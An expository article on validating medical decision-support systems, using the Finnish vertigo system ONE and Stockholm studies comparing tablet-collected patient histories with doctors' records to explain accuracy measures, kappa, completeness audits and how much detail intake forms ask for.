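# Validating medical decision-support systems on incomplete patient histories and missing diagnoses

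## What a validation needs from clinical records

A medical decision-support system is software that suggests a diagnosis, a risk or a treatment to a clinician. Some apply rules that specialists wrote, some learn from the records of past patients, and the newest run on language models. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* describes a typical example, AI Monshin, which is used at more than 1,400 medical facilities in Japan. A patient in the waiting room enters age, sex and a complaint on a tablet. The software picks about 20 follow-up questions, then produces a summary with ten possible diagnoses.

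Validation means measuring how often a finished system is right on patients whose data played no part in building it. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, add that the system must perform satisfactorily on those patients, and what counts as satisfactory depends on the use. A good result does not by itself show that the system helps anyone. In a randomized study described in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, GPT-4 did well on written cases by itself, but doctors with access to it did not reason significantly better than doctors with their usual resources.

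Most of what follows concerns the material on which people run validations, which is usually a collection of stored patient records.

### The patient's own account

The medical history, or anamnesis, is what the patient reports about symptoms, past illness, medicines, family and habits. It does not include examination findings or laboratory results.

Hampton, Harrison and colleagues (1975), in *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis*, tried to measure how much diagnosis depends on the history. Physicians at a general medical clinic wrote down a diagnosis after reading each new patient's referral letter and taking the history, and again after examining the patient. Two months later the team looked up the diagnosis the clinic had settled on. For 66 of 80 patients, the letter and the history had been enough to reach it. The examination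 was useful in seven patients, and laboratory tests in another seven.

The figure probably overstates the history's contribution somewhat. The history was judged against the clinic's own conclusion, which it had helped to form, and in 37 patients the final diagnosis was the one the family doctor had already made. The team also left out 40 patients who came with a diagnosis of high blood pressure, and warned against applying the result to emergencies. *Do you believe in the power of clinical examination?* (Benseñor, 2003) cites lower shares from other studies, with 76% for an American outpatient unit and 56% for a British series of 630 patients.

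Software depends on the history too. *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* (Fukuzawa, Yanagita and colleagues, 2024) tested the ChatGPT of June 2023 on 30 written cases. It named the right diagnosis in 23 from the history alone and in 28 once it also had examination findings and test results. That model is long out of date, but a stronger one would also have to guess in two of the cases it missed. One was an appendicitis case that did not mention the pain moving across the abdomen, and the other was a middle-ear infection case that did not mention the ear.

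### The test set, and a vertigo system called ONE

A validation needs the history in the form of a table. The test set has a row for each patient, a column for each field (one item on a form or in a record, such as "duration of attacks"), and a last column with the reference diagnosis, which is the diagnosis that counts as correct when someone scores the system's answer. Three invented rows show the layout:

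| Patient | Frequency of attacks | Duration of attacks | Hearing loss | Head injury | Reference diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weekly | 20 minutes to 4 hours | began over several years | no | Menière's disease |
| 2 | daily | under 1 minute | none | | benign positional vertigo |
| 3 | | | began suddenly | no | sudden deafness |

To run the test, an evaluator hides the last column, gives the system the rest of each row, and compares its answer with the hidden entry. The test is reliable only if the cells were filled in correctly and the last column is right.

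The fields in this table come from ONE, a Finnish system for diagnosing vertigo, the false sense that you or the room is moving. Varpa's 2018 dissertation, *On Knowledge Discovery Experimented with Otoneurological Data*, traces its development from the 1990s. Its developers meant it to help general practitioners diagnose patients, specialists collect data and students learn. Patients answered 105 questions about their symptoms and past illnesses. The system held 72 more fields, mostly results of hearing, balance and imaging tests, along with some values the software derived from other answers.

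It comes with two patient datasets. The Helsinki set has 1,030 patients across nine diagnoses, collected at Helsinki University Central Hospital over more than a decade from the early 1990s. The Tampere set has 253 patients across four diagnoses, collected at Tampere University Hospital in 2004 and 2005, after the team had revised the questionnaire. In both sets, the number of patients per diagnosis is very uneven.

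Experienced specialists confirmed every diagnosis and could consult both the patient's records and the questionnaire. The reference diagnosis therefore rests partly on the same answers that the system receives, which may make the system look slightly better than it is. The sets underrepresent simple cases because, as Varpa notes, general practitioners could handle these themselves and the hospitals mostly saw difficult ones. The sets also exclude patients whom the specialists could not diagnose. In one early round, 1,167 people filled in the questionnaire and only 872 received a definite diagnosis.

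ONE is an old system and not the state of the art. The review *Machine Learning Techniques for Differential Diagnosis of Vertigo and Dizziness* lists it as an early expert system. It is still a good case to study because few systems are documented in as much detail. Varpa prints the questionnaire and the share of missing values, for each diagnosis, in each field that the classification used.

### How ONE scores a disease

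ONE holds a description of each disease, made of two kinds of number. A weight expresses how much a field matters for that disease. A fitness value expresses how well a particular answer fits the disease, from 0 (does not fit) to 100 (the most typical answer), and the software rescales it to run from 0 to 1. Varpa, Iltanen and Juhola (2014), in *Genetic Algorithm Based Approach in Attribute Weighting for a Medical Data Set*, give the score of a disease *c* as

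$$S(c)=\frac{\sum_{a} x(a)\,w(c,a)\,f(c,a,j)}{\sum_{a} x(a)\,w(c,a)}$$

where *w* is the weight of field *a*, *f* is the fitness value of the patient's answer *j*, and *x* is 1 if the field has an answer and 0 if it is blank. The score is a weighted average over whatever fields happen to hold something. The disease with the highest score becomes the first suggestion.

Benign positional vertigo causes short spells when the head changes position. In Varpa's example, the field for attack frequency has weight 4, with fitness values of 100 for daily attacks and 43.82 for weekly ones. If a patient has weekly attacks, and another field has weight 2 and its answer has fitness 0.90, the score is (4 × 0.4382 + 2 × 0.90) / 6, or about 0.59.

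Adding a blank field of weight 4 leaves the score at 0.59, because the blank is left out of both the numerator and the denominator. The score alone therefore doesn't show that much of the information relevant to this disease is missing. For this reason, ONE also computes a lower bound, which assumes the worst possible answer in every blank, and an upper bound, which assumes the best. If the blank field's fitness can run from 0 to 1, the bounds here are about 0.36 and 0.76. A wide gap between the bounds warns that the missing answers could change the score considerably.

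The numbers can come from specialists or from data. *Nearest Neighbour Classification of Otoneurological Data* (Viikki, Tapani and colleagues, 2002) explains how to calculate them from data by counting how often each answer occurs among patients with the disease, then dividing by the count of the most common answer. Weekly attacks get 43.82 because they were about 44% as common as daily ones. On 246 test patients covering six diagnoses, ONE's first suggestion was right for 62.6% with the specialists' numbers and for 79.7% with equal weights and fitness values learned from 569 other patients. So the quality of the stored answers matters both for building a system like this and for testing it.

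### Internal and external validation

Testing a system on the same patients it learned from can be misleading. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) shows this with data from a trial of about 20,000 injured patients. It uses the c statistic, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who does not (0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect). A model built on all the patients scored 0.815, while models built on small samples and tested on those same samples scored anywhere from 0.7 to just under 1.

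Internal validation avoids this using one source of data. Viikki and colleagues split the Helsinki patients at random, with about 70% for learning and 30% for testing. Collins and colleagues advise against such splits because both parts end up smaller than they need to be. They prefer methods that reuse the data, such as cross-validation, in which researchers divide the patients into, say, ten groups, build the system on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on each group once.

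External validation uses patients from another source. They may come from the same place at a later time (temporal validation) or from a different place (geographical validation), and the Tampere set differs from the Helsinki set in both respects. Varpa compared several methods on the two sets. In cross-validation on the Helsinki set, the best method, a majority vote among the five most similar past patients, was right for 75.0% of patients, while ONE was right for 60.2%. When the methods were trained on the whole Helsinki set and tested on the Tampere patients, their accuracy ranged from 38.3% to 51.0%.

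I would not attribute that drop to any one cause. The hospital, the years and the questionnaire all changed together, and Varpa calls the Tampere results preliminary because the set is small and unbalanced. But some drop is normal. In the 2025 review *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, only a third of the studies tested their models on outside data, and where a direct comparison was possible, the c statistic often fell by 0.05 to 0.1. Collins and colleagues conclude that no model is ever permanently valid, because its performance will vary with place and time.

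### The measures

The percentages above are total accuracy, the share of all patients for whom the system's answer is right. It can hide a great deal. Behind the 62.6% that ONE reached with the specialists' numbers were 95.0% of the patients with traumatic vertigo and 30.8% of those with vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumour on the balance nerve. A validation therefore needs figures for each diagnosis, and these start from a two-by-two table. Here is an invented one for Menière's disease, an inner-ear disorder with attacks of vertigo, hearing loss and ringing in the ear:

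| | Has Menière's disease | Has something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System gives Menière's disease | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| System gives another diagnosis | 10 | 135 | 145 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system diagnoses with it (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the system does not diagnose with it (135 of 150, or 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of patients the system diagnoses with the disease who have it (40 of 55, or 73%).

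Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is in the test set. For example, a test set might contain 50 patients with Menière's disease and 150 without it. If the number without it rises to 1,000 while sensitivity and specificity stay the same, false alarms rise from 15 to 100, and the positive predictive value falls from 73% (40 of 55) to 29% (40 of 140).

The choice of reference diagnosis can greatly change a finding's measured predictive value. In *Diagnostic accuracy of history taking, physical examination, and auxiliary examination*, a review on thumb arthritis, pain at the base of the thumb had a positive predictive value of 60% under one X-ray definition of the disease and 3% under another that counted only eroded or remodelled joints.

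Each of these shares is an estimate from a limited number of patients, and a confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. The usual 95% interval, by Wilson's formula, runs from 67% to 89% for 40 of 50 patients and from 38% to 96% for 4 of 5, although both shares are 80%.

### Three defects in the records

Inconsistent recording means that the same fact is recorded in different ways for different patients, or for only some of them. Ford, Rooney and colleagues (2020), in *Can the Use of Bayesian Analysis Methods Correct for Incompleteness*, point out that a health record is a set of clinicians' working notes. One patient's dementia may appear as a coded diagnosis, another's as a code for memory trouble, and a third's only in free text. In the studies they collected, family doctors had recognized and recorded only about half of cases of dementia, depression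 and anxiety. Köpcke, Trinczek and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of data completeness in the electronic health record*, also found gaps in hospital records when they searched five German university hospitals for the patient characteristics that 15 clinical trials required. Structured fields existed for 55% of these characteristics and were filled in for 64% of patients, so only 35% of the required data was available in structured form. The forms also varied with each department's preferences.

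An over-specified form has more questions or answer options than users fill in or the number of cases can support. ONE's question about the frequency of attacks has six possible answers, and its smallest diagnosis in the Helsinki set has 20 patients. Each answer therefore gets about three patients on average, and a fitness value based on three people is close to noise. Detail can also burden the clinic. General practitioners in *Performance of artificial intelligence in the collection of patient history* often thought the software had gathered unnecessary history, such as an old ankle sprain, and found it slow to sift through.

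Rare and absent classes mean that the table has too few rows, or none, for some diagnoses, while the other two defects affect its cells. A class is a diagnosis the system can give, and it is absent if the test set has no case of it. ONE started with descriptions of 18 diseases, but the Helsinki set covers nine diagnoses, so at least half of those descriptions had no matching patient there. A rare class gets a result, but an unreliable one. The 2002 test had 12 patients with sudden deafness, so each of them shifts sensitivity for that diagnosis by about eight percentage points.

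### Why people use stored records anyway

Clinical records are cheap, already exist, and describe real patients. Ford and colleagues report that one British database of family doctors' records was the basis of 886 published papers in five years. Other sources take longer to collect or leave out some of the difficulties of practice. Hampton and colleagues needed four months of a weekly clinic to get 80 usable patients. Written cases are quick to use, but Fukuzawa and colleagues acknowledge that theirs included few other illnesses that could complicate the diagnosis, and that in practice someone must first obtain the history from the patient.

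Another advantage of stored records is that they may already include the follow-up needed to settle a diagnosis, whereas a test on today's patients has to wait for it. For example, sudden deafness and early Menière's disease can look alike, and Varpa notes that only follow-up separates them.

ONE's data fall between routine records and a purpose-built study. Patients answered a set questionnaire, so their histories are tidier than those in most hospital files. The test results are as patchy as in ordinary care, because doctors in Helsinki ordered only the examinations each patient needed. Even without a full set of tests for every patient, collecting the data took more than ten years.

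## Checking the recorded history against what patients say

If the history in the test set is wrong or incomplete, a system may give a poor answer because nobody recorded a fact it needed. Validators should therefore audit the history before scoring the system.

### The audit, step by step

The auditor first lists the fields the system uses. For ONE, these would be the patients' questionnaire and the test results, with the answers the software accepts for each field. The auditor then looks for each field in the stored data. Dentler, Cornet and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of data quality on computed Dutch hospital quality indicators*, did this at a university hospital in Amsterdam to calculate measures of the quality of bowel cancer surgery directly from the electronic record. Of the 14 items they needed, eight existed as structured fields and six, such as the number of lymph nodes examined,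 appeared only in free text.

Next, the values need a common format. *An overview of the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database* (Cushnan, Bennett and colleagues, 2021) describes a British collection of scans and clinical data from many hospitals. Some sites entered sex as M or F and others as 0 or 1. Some reported a measurement in milligrams per litre and others in nanograms, and some wrote dates in the American order. The team wrote software to clean the data, but it could not fully resolve the mixed units or ambiguous dates such as 03/04. Counting blank fields won't reveal these errors, because the fields contain values.

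Completeness, the share of patients for whom a field holds any value, is easy to calculate once the auditor has decided which patients to count. In the British database, the date of death was present for 15% of the patients with COVID, but for 66% of those the hospitals had recorded as dead. Dentler and colleagues excluded fields that apply only to some patients and counted "unknown" as missing. On that basis, average completeness was 50% in the hospital's record and 86% in a national register that surgeons fill in by hand.

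The auditor should calculate completeness separately for each site and period. In *Patients without records and records without patients*, researchers observed 1,030 consultations at clinics in rural China and found an electronic record for 76% of them. The share ranged from 0% at one village clinic to 98.7% at another, so the overall figure is a poor guide to either. Periods matter because forms and habits change. ONE's questionnaire, for example, changed between Helsinki and Tampere.

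A completed field can still be wrong, so the last step is to compare the records of a sample of patients with a second source, such as the patient, a recording of the consultation or a separate register. Dentler and colleagues counted an entry as correct if it had the same effect on the final calculation as the register's entry. For instance, a team meeting date that differed from the register's was counted as correct if both dates fell before the operation. Average correctness was 87%, but for chemotherapy only 15 of 73 entries were correct.

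That rule suits decision-support systems well. In ONE, recording daily attacks as weekly matters because it more than halves the fitness value for benign positional vertigo, while confusing two answers that have similar fitness values for every disease hardly matters.

### Two comparisons in Stockholm

Two detailed comparisons of this kind come from the emergency department of Danderyd University Hospital in Stockholm. Both used CLEOS, a rule-based program that interviews patients on a tablet and chooses each question based on their previous answers. Stable patients with chest pain used it while they waited. Doctors took their own histories during the same visit without seeing the tablet's data.

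Zakim, Brandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Computerized history-taking improves data quality for clinical decision-making*, compared doctors' records with data that 410 patients entered on a tablet, looking only at facts a doctor has to get by asking. In 213 of the doctors' records, the site of the pain was missing or too vague to place on the body, while all 410 patients had marked it on a picture. Information on whether the pain spread elsewhere was missing from 224 of the doctors' records, but from the tablet data of only eight patients.

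A system that combines fields needs all of them recorded for the same patient. Zakim and colleagues looked for records with four basic facts: the site of the pain, whether it spread to the jaw or neck, whether it began during physical activity, and whether the patient had used nitroglycerin, a drug that relieves heart pain. Three of the 410 records had all four, compared with 409 of the tablet interviews.

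When the record did have an entry, it often conflicted with the patient's own answer. Doctors had recorded jaw or neck pain for 30 patients, but 24 of them reported none on the tablet. Of the 68 patients whose records listed pain that started during physical activity, 14 gave the same answer on the tablet.

Brandberg, Sundberg and colleagues (2024), in *Are medical history data fit for risk stratification of patients*, studied 1,000 patients from the same trial. Recruitment overlapped with that of the smaller comparison, so this study is not an independent repetition. The researchers checked whether each source held enough data to calculate three risk scores that doctors use to decide which patients with chest pain can safely go home. One is the HEART score, which adds up points for history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin (a blood marker of damage to the heart muscle).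 A total of four or more means the patient is not at low risk.

The HEART score could be calculated for 75% of patients from their own tablet entries and for 31% from the doctors' records. For T-MACS, which relies more on troponin, the shares were 83% and 25%. For EDACS, which relies on symptoms and risk factors, they were 74% and 10%. The paper's results text gives 7% instead of 10%, but its abstract gives 10%, which matches the table's count of 103 of 1,000 patients.

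These percentages rest on a lenient standard for both sources. The team counted a score as calculable if the available points already reached the threshold for "not low risk", even with other fields blank, and a sufficiently high troponin result was enough by itself. When the team required every item of history, the HEART score could be calculated for 67% of patients from the tablet and for none from the records.

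The gaps later limited a validation study. *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out* (Brandberg, Sundberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how well scores based on the tablet data predicted heart problems over the next 30 days. The doctors' histories were too incomplete to calculate HEART scores for comparison, so the study used the decision to admit the patient or send them home as a stand-in for the doctor's assessment of risk.

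### Agreement beyond chance

Where both sources have an answer, the simplest measure is the share of patients for whom the answers match. It can flatter a poor record. Sweating, one of the symptoms that doctors ask about when they suspect a heart attack, shows how. In the larger comparison, 518 patients had an answer about it in both sources:

| | Record: sweating | Record: no sweating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
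| Tablet: sweating | 35 | 96 | 131 |
| Tablet: no sweating | 18 | 369 | 387 |
| Total | 53 | 465 | 518 |

The answers match for 35 + 369 = 404 patients, or 78%. But most people in both sources did not sweat, and two sources that mostly contain "no" will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each source contains a "yes". The tablet has "yes" for 131 of the 518 patients and the record for 53, so by chance both would have "yes" for 0.253 × 0.102, or about 2.6%. Both would have "no" for 0.747 × 0.898, or about 67.1%. That makes *p*ₑ about 0.697, and kappa is (0.780 − 0.697) / (1 − 0.697), or about 0.275 before rounding, which Brandberg and colleagues give as 0.28. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so agreement between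 the two sources was little more than a quarter of what was possible beyond chance.

A well-known weakness of kappa is that it can be low even when raters agree on most cases, if nearly all the cases fall into one category. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, illustrate this with two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide which were fit for breeding. The vets agreed on 53, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the dogs passed. When the researchers altered the data so that passes and failures were about equally common, with the vets still agreeing on 53, kappa rose to 0.77. The researchers also warn that the usual verbal labels for kappa, such as "fair" or "moderate", rest on somewhat arbitrary cut-offs.

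The low kappa for sweating is not just a result of most patients not sweating, since most patients didn't have diabetes either and its kappa was high. Both sources had an answer about diabetes for 293 patients. The agreement expected by chance was 68%, close to the 70% for sweating, but the actual agreement was 95% and kappa was 0.85.

For a validation, the most telling figure is often the simplest. Of the 131 patients who reported sweating to the tablet, the record has it for 35, or 27%. Kappa alone does not show that the errors run mostly in one direction. Here are the figures for six fields, calculated from the counts that Brandberg and colleagues published:

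| Field | Records with an answer (of 1,000) | Agreement where both have one | Kappa | Patients reporting it whose record agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central chest pain | 962 | 58% | 0.25 | 242 of 605 (40%) |
| Sweating | 646 | 78% | 0.28 | 35 of 131 (27%) |
| Pain spreading to the arm | 354 | 85% | 0.70 | 120 of 132 (91%) |
| High blood pressure | 612 | 87% | 0.74 | 208 of 238 (87%) |
| Diabetes | 377 | 95% | 0.85 | 51 of 54 (94%) |
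| Known coronary disease | 455 | 96% | 0.91 | 107 of 113 (95%) |

Diabetes is missing from most records but nearly always correct when recorded, while the site of the pain is almost always recorded but often doesn't match the patient's answer. An audit that checked only completeness would have ranked these fields in the wrong order for accuracy. The last column covers only patients with an answer in both sources, so it doesn't show how many cases the blank records would add.

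The figure for central chest pain is also odd because Zakim and colleagues found no usable pain site in about half of the records, while Brandberg and colleagues found an answer about central pain in 96%, at the same hospital and over much of the same period. The difference probably comes from the rules for reading the records. Brandberg and colleagues converted each entry into "yes" or "no" for the risk scores, and a description too vague to place on a drawing of the chest may still be enough for a "yes" or "no". An audit should therefore publish its reading rules along with its percentages.

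The precision of this check depends on how many patients report the symptom, not on the size of the whole sample. The record had sweating for 35 of the 131 patients who reported it, which gives a 95% interval of 20% to 35%. In a sample a tenth of the size, about 13 patients would report sweating. If the record had it for three of them, the interval would be 8% to 50%, which is too wide to decide whether to trust the field.

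### When a blank might mean "no"

The kappas above leave out patients with a blank in either source. This might be unfair to the doctors, since a doctor may ask about sweating, hear that there was none, and write nothing. Brandberg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, counting every blank as "no". They report that the result supported their original findings on agreement.

The published counts allow a rough check for individual fields. On the tablet, 62 patients reported diabetes, and 54 of them had an entry about it in the record. The other eight were among the 495 patients who answered the tablet's question but had a blank in the record, so a blank for diabetes nearly always did mean "no". For high blood pressure, 78 of the 310 patients with a blank reported having the condition, or one in four. Counting blanks as "no" would therefore do little harm for diabetes but would miss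 many cases of high blood pressure. An auditor who has a second source should do this calculation for each field before choosing how the validation will treat blanks.

### How far to trust the comparisons

Patients' entries can also be wrong, and kappa doesn't show which source is at fault when the two disagree. Of the 85 patients whom doctors had recorded as current smokers and who answered the tablet's question about smoking, 33 denied that they smoked. The records may have been out of date, or some patients may not have answered honestly. Zakim and colleagues dropped two patients who seemed to have entered false answers on purpose. They also found a programming error that had kept CLEOS from showing six patients the question about whether their pain spread. In *Underutilization of information and knowledge in everyday medical practice*, an earlier test of computerized histories by Zakim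 and others, the computer missed angina (pain from a poor blood supply to the heart) in two patients whose doctors had found it.

Patients may also answer differently the second time someone asks. Some used the tablet before seeing the doctor and some afterwards, and Brandberg and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they did not test whether the order mattered. Zakim and colleagues found similar discrepancies in 30 patients who had seen a doctor first or had paused for more than ten minutes, but that is a small sample for ruling out an effect.

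Old age also limits what patients can report. Lindner, Slagman and colleagues (2015), in *Medical History of Elderly Patients in the Emergency Setting*, followed 104 patients aged 75 or over at an emergency unit in Berlin. Only 16 could name their medicines, illnesses, allergies and family doctor without help from documents or other people. For such patients, a relative or the family doctor's file is a better second source than the patient's own answers on a tablet computer.

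These objections matter most for disagreements about symptoms, where the pain may have changed between the two conversations. They don't explain the blanks, because a record that omits the site of the pain is incomplete however good the patient's memory is.

The choice of patients probably made the tablet look better than it would in everyday use. During the study, 13,044 people came with chest pain, and the team enrolled 1,000 of them at times when research staff were on duty. They left out anyone who could not read Swedish or manage the tablet. Only 20% of those enrolled had arrived by ambulance, against 30% of comparable patients with chest pain. According to *Use of Self-Reported Computerized Medical History Taking for Acute Chest Pain*, which covers the first 500 patients, people aged 70 and over were less likely to finish the main parts of the interview. The effect of the selection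 on the doctors' records is harder to judge. Stable patients who speak the doctor's language should be among the easiest to take a history from, so the records of patients who were not enrolled may be no better.

Both studies have authors who worked on the software being tested. Karolinska Institutet's *The AI that listens to the patient* (2020) names David Zakim as the original developer of CLEOS and Helge Brandberg as one of the people behind the current version, and credits three more researchers with helping to adapt it. All five are authors of the 410-patient study, and four of them wrote the 1,000-patient study with one other colleague. A public university owns CLEOS, and the team reports no commercial interest. But people who have built a tool tend to want it to do well, and these researchers had some room for judgement in deciding what a vague note meant. The two students who extracted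 the doctors' notes for the smaller study had also recruited the patients. In the larger study, staff followed a written protocol, but nobody double-checked what they extracted.

The comparison also favours a program designed to ask about chest pain over notes that doctors wrote for other purposes. The hospital's record system had no structured place for the risk scores. The doctors may well have known more than they wrote down, but a system validated on their notes receives only what is in them.

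### Evidence from recordings and other hospitals

Recordings of consultations avoid most of these problems because they do not depend on the patient's memory or on a rival program. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, recorded nine trainee emergency doctors in the United States with 180 patients. They compared the audio with the part of the note that lists symptoms by body system, such as the heart or the skin. The notes covered a median of 14 systems, compared with five in the audio. The recordings confirmed 755 of 1,961 documented systems, or 38.5%.

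Much of the gap came from a stock phrase stating that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as covering all 14. Even without that phrase, the recordings confirmed only 54%. A "no" in a record may therefore answer a question that nobody asked. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, one patient complained that a cardiologist's notes repeatedly listed symptoms as denied when they had never come up.

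The size of this effect may be particular to the American system, where payment depends partly on what doctors document. The study is also small, and three of the original 12 doctors withdrew after learning its real purpose. But the way the researchers checked their own reading is a good model for any audit. The people who extracted the notes did not know what was on the audio, and two readers agreed on more than 90% of the items in 20 randomly chosen cases.

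Whether a note records a topic also depends on who raised it. Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, compared video recordings of 49 visits to American veterans' clinics with the notes. The notes included psychological or social matters 92% of the time when the clinician raised them, but only 45% of the time when the patient did.

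*Comparison of recognition of symptom burden in MPN*, a larger study that did not test interview software, found a similar gap for unintended weight loss, a symptom that can be confirmed by weighing the patient. It covers 2,687 German patients with a group of chronic blood cancers. Weight loss in the previous six months appeared in 26% of the patients' reports and 6% of the physicians'. Among the 120 patients who rated the problem at seven or more out of ten, physicians had reported it for only 45.

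The British COVID database was much more complete in some fields than in others. It recorded whether the patient had heart disease or chronic kidney disease for about 90% of those with COVID, but the use of three common groups of drugs for only 40% to 43%, and smoking status for only 25%. A system that relies on smoking status would therefore lack it for most of these patients. Most of the clinical fields were less than half complete, even after the team had cleaned the data. Hospital staff were filling in spreadsheets during a pandemic, so ordinary records may be more complete.

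ONE's stored history consists of the patients' own answers, so an auditor would have to check it against the hospital notes instead. They could sample patients from the early and late years in Helsinki, and from Tampere, and compare their answers about attack frequency, hearing loss and head injury with the notes. Where the two differ, the auditor would have to call the patient or a relative to find out which is right.

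## Choosing how much detail an intake form asks for

Some of the blanks and doubtful answers that an audit finds come from forms that ask for too much detail. Vertigo systems tend to have long forms. ONE has 177 fields, the German registry DizzyReg has over 300 according to *Machine Learning Techniques for Differential Diagnosis of Vertigo and Dizziness*, and EMBalance, a European system for balance disorders, has roughly 350 optional fields.

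### Why long forms leave blanks

Many detailed questions apply only to some patients. ONE has a field for how a hearing loss began, which does not apply to a patient who hears normally. It also has fields for the results of tests that doctors order only when needed.

Long forms are also hard to keep consistent. When Varpa and the specialists compared ONE's paper questionnaire with the software, they found that each had questions the other lacked. Patients who filled in the paper form could not answer the software-only questions, so those fields started out blank.

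Varpa dropped nearly every field that was blank for more than 35% of the Helsinki patients, which left 94 fields. Of these, 46 are blank for fewer than 5% of patients. Across all 94, 9.8% of the values are missing, so a patient has a value in about 85 fields on average. Only 22 of the 1,030 patients (2.1%) have a value in every field.

To see what this says about the blanks, suppose that every value had the same 9.8% chance of being missing, whatever happened to the others. The expected number of complete patients would be

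$$1030 \times 0.902^{94} \approx 0.06$$

The real number is about 350 times as high, so the blanks must be concentrated in some patients, while others have few or none. Differences in how often each field is blank can't explain the gap, because allowing for them makes the expected number even smaller. Varpa does not report how the blanks are spread across patients. One likely cause is that a patient who skipped a hearing test lacks every result from it. Another is that the software derives some fields from others, so one unanswered question can leave several blanks.

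Some classification methods accept only complete rows. An evaluator who met this requirement by dropping everyone with missing values would lose 98% of the patients, although those dropped lacked only about nine values each on average. That would leave 22 people for nine diagnoses, and they might be unusual, for example because their doctors ordered every test.

The number of fields has a large effect on how many patients are complete. This table gives the share of patients with no blanks at all, if blanks fall independently:

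| Number of fields | Each field 90% complete | Each field 95% complete | Each field 99% complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43% | 66% | 92% |
| 38 | 2% | 14% | 68% |
| 94 | 0.005% | 0.8% | 39% |

In an earlier study, specialists judged 38 of ONE's fields to be central. If every field is 95% complete, cutting the form from 94 fields to 38 raises the share of patients with complete records from 0.8% to 14%. Reaching 14% with all 94 fields would require each field to be about 98% complete. Real forms usually have more complete records than the table shows because blanks tend to cluster in the same patients, but cutting fields still raises the share.

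### Too many answer options

Extra answer options also leave fewer patients for each option. In a group as small as the 20 Helsinki patients with benign recurrent vertigo, some options will be empty by chance. If one in ten people with the disease has monthly attacks, a sample of 20 has a 12% chance (0.9^20) of including none of them. ONE would then learn a fitness value of 0 for monthly attacks, the value for an answer that doesn't fit the disease at all. Combining questions makes this worse. Attack frequency and attack duration have six options each, so 20 patients would leave at least 16 of the 36 combinations empty.

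Before the Tampere data collection, the specialists working on ONE decided that fewer options were enough to describe the diseases and merged options in most of the multiple-choice questions. The team then had to check the stored disease descriptions and update them where necessary, because the weights and fitness values referred to the old options. Varpa does not report how merging alone affected accuracy.

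Merging can also remove useful information. The example below uses ONE's fitness values for benign positional vertigo, from which the patient counts can be worked out. The last column is a hypothetical merger of the three rarest kinds of attack into "monthly or less often":

| Frequency of attacks | Patients | Fitness value | Fitness value after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 89 | 100 | 100 |
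| Weekly | 39 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Monthly | 17 | 19.1 | 43.8 |
| Less than once a month | 21 | 23.6 | 43.8 |
| Less than once a year | 1 | 1.1 | 43.8 |
| No attacks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The merged option has 17 + 21 + 1 = 39 patients, the same number as "weekly", so ONE could no longer use this question to distinguish weekly attacks from less frequent attacks when scoring benign positional vertigo. A patient with one attack every few years would look fairly typical.

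This disease has enough patients for six options, but benign recurrent vertigo does not. Since ONE stores separate fitness values for each disease, its developers could keep six options on the form and merge them only when calculating the values for small diseases. Merging the options on the form itself would lose detail that can't be recovered later. But if patients can't reliably choose between neighbouring options, the form is better without the extra detail.

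### Eight questions from Munich

Strobl, Grözinger and colleagues (2021), in *A Set of Eight Key Questions Helps to Classify Common Vestibular Disorders*, tried to find out how short a vertigo history can be. They asked specialists which questions matter most when taking a history, and 21 people from 16 countries responded with 152 statements. The team sorted these into topics and found 98 matching variables in DizzyReg, which covers patients at a specialist centre in Munich. Ten categories, including alcohol and pressure changes as triggers, had no match, so the study could not test them.

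The team then built a classification tree from 1,066 patients with seven diagnoses. A tree sorts patients by one question at a time into groups that are increasingly alike, and gives everyone in a final group the same diagnosis. The finished tree needed only eight variables:

- how long attacks last
- whether the patient feels a spinning sensation
- hearing problems
- whether turning in bed sets off an attack
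- whether sport or heavy housework does
- age
- trouble walking in the dark
- vomiting

For example, if attacks last under two minutes and turning in bed sets them off, the tree gives a diagnosis of benign positional vertigo, which was correct for 55 patients. A second route gives the same diagnosis for people over 60 with longer attacks, the same trigger and no hearing problems, and it was correct for 21 more. Together the two routes found 76 of the 134 patients with the disease, or 56.7%.

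Across all seven diagnoses, the tree was right for 450 of 1,066 patients, or 42.2%, although the abstract reports "almost 50%". Sensitivity was lowest, at 20.2%, for unilateral vestibulopathy, a loss of function in one balance organ. Accuracy may be below 42.2% in new patients, because the tree seems to have been tested on the same patients used to build it. The team used cross-validation to decide how far to simplify the tree, but the counts behind the 42.2% match the groups in the final tree.

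Strobl and colleagues compare the tree's 42.2% accuracy with the 14% expected from guessing at random among seven diagnoses. A stricter comparison is the 32.5% accuracy of giving every patient the most common diagnosis, functional dizziness (dizziness that damage to the balance system does not explain). However, the team gave rare diagnoses extra weight so that the tree would not favour common ones, which lowers total accuracy. The tree's average sensitivity over the seven diagnoses was 42%, against 14% for always giving the same diagnosis, so the eight questions do provide information about the diagnosis.

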